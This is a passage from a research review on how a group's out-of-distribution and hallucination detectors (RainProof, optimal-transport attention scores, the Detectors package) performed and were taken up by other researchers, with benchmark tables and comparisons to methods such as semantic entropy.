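Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on translation and dialogue models. In the language test, a model received text in a language close to the one it was trained on, such as Catalan for a Spanish model or Afrikaans for a Dutch one. In the subject test, the text was in the right language but came from medical or parliamentary documents. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. "Likelihood" is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it generated.

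| Unfamiliar input | RainProof, uniform | RainProof, reference set | Mahalanobis | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 95 | 88 | 92 | 78 |
| Subject | 85 | 86 | 78 | 73 |
| Dialogue | 79 | 86 | 84 | 65 |

The results were weaker on BLOOMZ, a large language model that follows written instructions, with German as the unfamiliar language. The uniform version scored 58%, not far above chance, and the reference version scored 71%.

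Operators usually reject OOD inputs to avoid bad outputs, so the researchers also checked whether the remaining translations were better. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. They set each detector to reject about 20% of familiar sentences.

Filtering worked well for unfamiliar languages. Translations from those languages averaged 18.3 BLEU, against 60.5 for familiar ones, so there was a lot of bad output to remove. The uniform version of RainProof rejected 83% of the unfamiliar sentences and raised the average from 50.1 for all sentences, familiar and unfamiliar, to 61.6 for those it kept.

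There was much less to gain from rejecting sentences on unfamiliar subjects, because the models still translated them reasonably well, scoring 43.3 BLEU against 46.9 for familiar subjects. The reference version detected unfamiliar text fairly well, rejecting 63% of these sentences, but it discarded many of the better translations, and the average for the remaining unfamiliar sentences fell to 37.4.

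The likelihood baseline also shows a mismatch between detecting unfamiliar inputs and improving translation quality. It was worse than RainProof at recognising unfamiliar subjects, but filtering with it raised the overall average from 46.2 to 50.9, compared with 48.0 for the uniform version, and rejected fewer sentences. The comparison is slightly uneven because the translation model received a little more fine-tuning for this baseline. Still, OOD detection predicted output quality well only when the model handled the unfamiliar inputs badly. An operator who mainly cares about quality would do better to test for it directly.

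### Hallucination without an unfamiliar input

The medical and parliamentary sentences show that a model can translate unfamiliar text well, but a model can also hallucinate on text much like its training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) documented such hallucinations in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a German-English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate sentences from the remaining third, after removing noisy pairs. Some of the translations were hallucinations even though the inputs came from the same source as the training data.

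Professional translators labelled 3,415 of the outputs. They found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with ordinary errors and 294 hallucinations, which the authors sorted into three types:

- **Fully detached** (118): the output has nothing to do with the source. The model turned a sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view into "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
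- **Strongly detached** (90): the output keeps a fragment of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
- **Oscillatory** (86): the output repeats itself, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

Hallucinations make up 9% of this dataset, compared with a natural rate of 0.2% to 2% estimated in earlier studies. The translations were chosen because existing detection methods flagged them as suspicious, so the dataset may under-represent hallucinations that all of those methods miss.

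### Detecting hallucinations by optimal transport

Martins and Guerreiro then worked with Colombo and Piantanida on a detector for hallucinated translations. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses the translation model's attention to detect them. Each time the model generates a token, it assigns the source tokens weights that sum to one. A large weight means that the source token contributed heavily to that step. Averaging the weights over all the steps shows how the model distributed its attention across the source sentence. In many hallucinations, nearly all the attention falls on one or two irrelevant tokens, such as the full stop.

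Optimal transport measures how far apart two distributions are by the least movement needed to turn one into the other. The simplest version of the detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures the movement needed to spread the attention evenly over the source. It counts every move equally, whatever the distance, so its score is the share of attention that has to move. In a four-token source sentence with attention (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), a share of 0.60 must leave the first token to reach 0.25 everywhere. With attention (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), only 0.10 has to move, so the first pattern is more suspicious.

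Attention is not spread perfectly evenly in good translations either, so another version, Wass-to-Data, compares each new translation's attention pattern with those of 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure rated highly. It selects up to 1,000 patterns from translations of similar length and averages the transport cost to the four closest. In this version, the transport cost rises with the distance attention has to move along the sentence. A combined detector, Wass-Combo, uses the uniform score when it is extreme and the data-based score otherwise. None of the versions needs labelled hallucinations.

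The table gives the AUROC on the labelled dataset. CometKiwi and LaBSE are separate large models. CometKiwi was trained to predict human ratings of translations, and LaBSE was trained to match sentences with the same meaning across languages.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
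| Wass-Combo | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Likelihood | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Wass-Combo beat the translation model's likelihood, the best earlier detector that needs no other model, by almost 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from oscillatory hallucinations. Fully detached hallucinations were already easy to catch, and the likelihood was slightly better at detecting strongly detached ones. LaBSE was the best detector overall, but it requires running a second model.

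Wass-Combo flagged 47.6% of the other translations when set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, and LaBSE flagged 26.9%. Those figures are probably worse than a user would see in practice, because the dataset consists largely of translations that some method had already flagged as suspicious. But they show that attention alone can't separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes and odd but correct translations.

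Wass-Combo misses some hallucinations because it judges a translation by the model's attention to the source. If the model copies the German sentence unchanged, its attention moves along the source word by word, as in a good translation, so the score stays low. A simple text comparison would catch such copies, according to the paper. The detector also misses mild repetition, such as "design and design", and strongly detached translations that keep much of the source.

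Some of the weakness comes from using only the last layer of the part of the model that writes the translation. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, computed a similar uniform score at all six layers. For fully detached hallucinations, the AUROC was 94.6% at the third layer and 75.0% at the last. On summaries, the approach classified about 57% correctly, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. A summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate their meaning, in which case the attention pattern looks normal.

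## Open-source tools and use by other researchers, 2023 to 2026

Dadalto's two open-source packages, both from 2023, help other researchers test detectors on images (Detectors) and text (Todd). Neither seems to have become a standard tool. Outside researchers have used some of the group's methods, usually as one comparison among many. The methods' published rankings are mostly unimpressive, although a reversed sign may have distorted some of them.

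### Detectors and Todd

Detectors is a Python package from May 2023 with more than 20 methods for detecting OOD images. It also supplies datasets, trained classifiers and performance measures for comparing the methods. It works only with images and with models written in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. Its benchmarks cover MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. Users can fix the random seed so that others can repeat the run.

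A benchmark run has five steps, each taking a line or two of code:

1. Load a classifier, such as a ResNet-18 network already trained on CIFAR-10.
2. Load the image preparation that this classifier expects.
3. Create the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The package fetches the OOD images and checks that the files are intact.
4. Choose a detector by name, such as "msp" for maximum softmax.
5. Run the benchmark and print the results.

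To test a different detector, the user changes the name in step 4. Researchers can add their own detectors with the `register_detector` function. A detector only has to take images and return scores to run on the same benchmarks as the others. One that must first learn from training data, such as the Mahalanobis detector, uses a longer template with a fitting step.

The package includes two of the group's own methods, DOCTOR and Igeood, but neither runs in its strongest version by default. DOCTOR's default settings omit the small change to the input pixels that produced its most credible gains. Igeood is available only in the version that uses the classifier's outputs, although its larger gains came from using the hidden layers. With the default settings, DOCTOR should therefore do about as well as maximum softmax, and Igeood only slightly better than ODIN.

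Dadalto also lists Todd and ToddBenchmark, from February 2023, as an open-source package for research on OOD detection in text, which Detectors does not cover. The package's number of users is unknown.

### Usage and maintenance

In October 2025, the open-source software index ecosyste.ms listed 356 downloads of the Detectors package in the previous month. The package had 12 stars on GitHub, no forks (copies that other developers make to change the code) and one other package that depended on it. That one dependent was enough to place it in the top 4.8% of Python packages by number of dependents, so the percentile means very little.

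As of June 2026, Eduardo Dadalto's ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, which labels 95% of test images correctly, had 1,646 downloads in a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. His other models seem to get much less use. In May 2026, his Hugging Face page listed 26 models, and the ten most recently updated had between two and seven downloads each.

Download counts don't show how many people used a package or model, or what they used it for. An automated test that reinstalls a package every night adds about 30 downloads a month. Someone might also download the ResNet-18 to attack or compress it as an ordinary classifier, without ever running a detector.

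Detectors appears to be unmaintained. Its latest release was almost two years old in October 2025. In May 2026, the online demonstration showed an error, and none of the models had changed since April 2023. The package's page on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, still described version 0.1.11 as "under development" in May 2024. The page also directs bug reports to the repository of ruptures, a different package, apparently because of text left over from a template. The code on GitHub may have changed since the latest release, but anyone installing the package in the usual way would not get those changes.

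### Igeood and the larger OOD benchmarks

Papers and code are better evidence of a method's influence than downloads. A citation shows only that an author knew of the method, while its use as a baseline means that someone ran it. An implementation in someone else's library makes the method easy for others to run. The strongest evidence is a new method that builds on the idea.

OpenOOD is a larger project than Detectors, with a public leaderboard and contributors from several universities. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a version with 40 methods and benchmarks that go up to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tune detectors on OOD images whose categories do not appear in the test. Igeood's tuning experiments lacked this separation.

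The main OpenOOD results cover 20 post-hoc methods, but not Igeood or DOCTOR. DOCTOR's absence is unsurprising, since it is meant to catch wrong predictions, not out-of-distribution inputs. Igeood's absence is more notable because the OpenOOD team gave priority to methods from leading conferences and journals that had public code, and Igeood met both conditions.

OpenOOD also indirectly weakens the case for Igeood. Igeood's largest gains were over Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which combines several hidden layers. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of that detector and of maximum softmax in OpenOOD. "Similar" OOD images show the same kind of content as the familiar ones, and "distant" ones show content such as digits and textures.

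| Familiar images | OOD images | Mahalanobis, several layers | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 60.4 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distant | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 46.3 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Distant | 66.0 | 77.8 |

These figures show that a detector can beat the Mahalanobis detector by a wide margin and still be worse than the simplest baseline. They don't measure Igeood itself, and the two studies used different networks and tuning.

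Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best in every test. ASH was the best post-hoc method for distant OOD images on ImageNet, at 95.7%, but it reached only 78.5% on CIFAR-10, well below maximum softmax. This supports the premise of *Combine and Conquer* that different detectors fail on different images.

PyTorch-OOD, another library of OOD detectors, has an example script called *OpenOOD v1.5* that runs 29 of them on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, again without Igeood or DOCTOR. The script leaves out detectors that need extra software or specially trained weights. Igeood's output-only version needs neither, so the library probably doesn't include it. There is no sign so far that anyone outside the group has added Igeood to a library.

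### DOCTOR in selective classification

DOCTOR was designed for selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when it is not confident enough. Outside researchers Cattelan and Silva (2023) criticized it in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. They show that DOCTOR's D-beta version is equivalent to maximum softmax, and suspect that the limited number of thresholds caused the reported gap between the two.

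They also point out that the two methods put their thresholds on different scales, which helps explain why D-beta's results suffered more. If the largest probability, m, ranges from 0.3 to 1 and most predictions have a value above 0.99, 1,000 thresholds spaced evenly along m would put about 14 between 0.99 and 1. Spacing 1,000 thresholds evenly along D-beta's score, (1 − m) / m, would put only about four in the part of the scale that covers the same predictions. D-beta's curve is therefore much coarser where most of the predictions are. Cattelan and Silva avoided the problem by using standard software that tries every possible threshold.

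Other researchers have not always included DOCTOR in their comparisons. A set of results in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) covers 18 methods, including maximum softmax, but not DOCTOR. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), on systems that answer questions about video and sound, presents DOCTOR as a robust baseline that takes little compute. It repeats the original argument that the squared probabilities capture information that maximum softmax ignores, but criticizes DOCTOR for using only the final outputs and missing signs of uncertainty in the model's intermediate layers. Rel-U, the group's successor to DOCTOR, has the same limitation because it also works from the softmax probabilities.

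### RainProof's scores in LM-Polygraph

Of the group's methods, RainProof has had the clearest uptake. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library for estimating how uncertain a language model is, includes two scores credited to Darrin and colleagues. Both measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution, one with the Rényi divergence and the other with the Fisher-Rao distance. Neither is the version of RainProof that compares an output with a reference set of normal outputs.

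The library's developers tested its methods on question answering, translation and summarisation with two language models. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) discarded outputs, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 is as good as a perfect ordering, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative score is worse than random. The table gives results by output length in characters.

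| Output length | RainProof, Rényi | RainProof, Fisher-Rao | Mean token entropy | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 7–24 | −0.54 | −0.31 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 25–85 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 86–138 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
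| 211–1,000 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Sequence probability is the probability that the model gave to its whole output. It beat both RainProof scores at every length, perhaps partly because Darrin and colleagues designed RainProof to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than poor outputs.

The scores may also have had the wrong sign. The benchmark treats high values as indicating uncertainty, but the formulas in its appendix measure distance from the uniform distribution, which grows as the model becomes more confident. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, report that both scores in LM-Polygraph measure confidence, and they reversed the sign before using them. The RainProof paper contains a similar mix-up about direction.

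A reversed sign would explain the Rényi score's −0.54 for outputs of 7 to 24 characters. Mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, scored +0.54 on the same outputs. The two measures are closely related because the Rényi divergence approaches a constant minus the entropy as RainProof's parameter alpha approaches 1. But a reversed sign can't easily explain the Rényi score's positive results for outputs of 25 to 138 characters, where entropy also did well. The 2024 benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how well RainProof works.

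Agnimo and colleagues offer a better test because they corrected the sign. They compared 46 uncertainty measures on four hallucination tasks and three language models. Neither RainProof score was among the seven measures with the highest average AUROC, which included sequence probability and even response length. But the researchers did not single out RainProof's scores as consistently poor.

Other groups have tried the Rényi and Fisher-Rao scores for different purposes. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) includes both among its uncertainty methods for deciding when a language model should look up information before answering. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) uses them as alternatives in a fairness measure that accounts for a model's uncertainty. The choice of score considerably changed the ranking of eight language models: Pythia-1B came first with the Rényi score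 and sixth with the Fisher-Rao score, though Mistral-7B was last with both. The paper recommends a measure like perplexity, which is based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, because it explains the models' behaviour better.

### The optimal-transport detector in translation research

The group tested its attention-based detector on labelled hallucinations from German-to-English translation, and later work gives reason to doubt that such results carry over to other languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) released human-labelled translations in 18 directions, including languages with little training data. They re-examined earlier detection methods and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold.

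*OTTAWA* (2024) uses the group's detector as a baseline on the HalOmi dataset of 2,865 examples. Like the detector, it uses optimal transport, but to match words in the source with words in the translation. Unmatched source words may point to an omission, and unmatched translated words may point to a hallucination. Optimal transport is a general tool with many uses, so its use here doesn't show that the idea came from the group.

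In a 2026 study, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk built more clearly on the detector by extending a similar attention score to every layer and to summaries.

### Hallucination detection in 2025 and 2026

Current research on hallucination in large language models relies mainly on other methods. A common one is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. The user asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra and four mean Sydney. If each answer counts equally, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten mean Canberra, it is zero, even if every answer is worded differently.

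RainProof's scores can't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. If a model splits its next-token probabilities between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", it scores as uncertain even though both answers mean the same thing. RainProof takes less compute than methods that compare several answers because it needs only one, but it also needs the full next-token probabilities. Many commercial services return only text, which can be enough for methods that compare several answers.

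Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort the available detectors into five families:

- **Retrieval** methods check the output against outside sources.
- **Uncertainty** methods use the model's confidence.
- **Embedding** methods compare numerical representations of texts.
- **Learning** methods train a detector on labelled examples.
- **Self-consistency** methods compare several answers to the same question.

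RainProof's scores fit best among uncertainty-based methods, which Alansari and Luqman say often miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. They conclude that no single approach works well everywhere and recommend combining approaches.

The 2026 comparison by Agnimo and colleagues supports that conclusion. Most uncertainty measures were useful for short factual answers but much weaker at recognising answers that went beyond a supplied document. For Llama-2-13B, answer length was the best predictor on that second task, with an AUROC of 75%. The model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest. Attention-based measures came next, at 69%, so the model's internal states carry some information. All three models in the study were small and dated from 2023, so the ranking may differ for the much stronger models of 2026.

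OOD detectors that measure how far a text's internal representation lies from the training data did particularly badly in the study. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the correct ones. The German-English hallucinations posed a similar difficulty because their inputs also looked ordinary.

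Some researchers still see a close connection between the two problems. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a procedure from OOD detection. They compute four scores for a question, including semantic entropy, and compare each with the scores of 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably. If 19 of those questions score at least as high, the p-value is (19 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.02. The procedure then combines the four p-values, correcting for testing several scores at once. It had the highest AUROC in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy alone, though a popular baseline, had the lowest AUROC of all five methods in three of the eight.

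The approach resembles *Combine and Conquer*, which also turned detector scores into p-values and pooled them. But Li and colleagues do not cite any work by Piantanida's group. They took their procedure from a 2023 paper on OOD detection by Akshayaa Magesh, Venugopal Veeravalli, Anirban Roy and Susmit Jha, so the resemblance is not evidence that the group influenced them.
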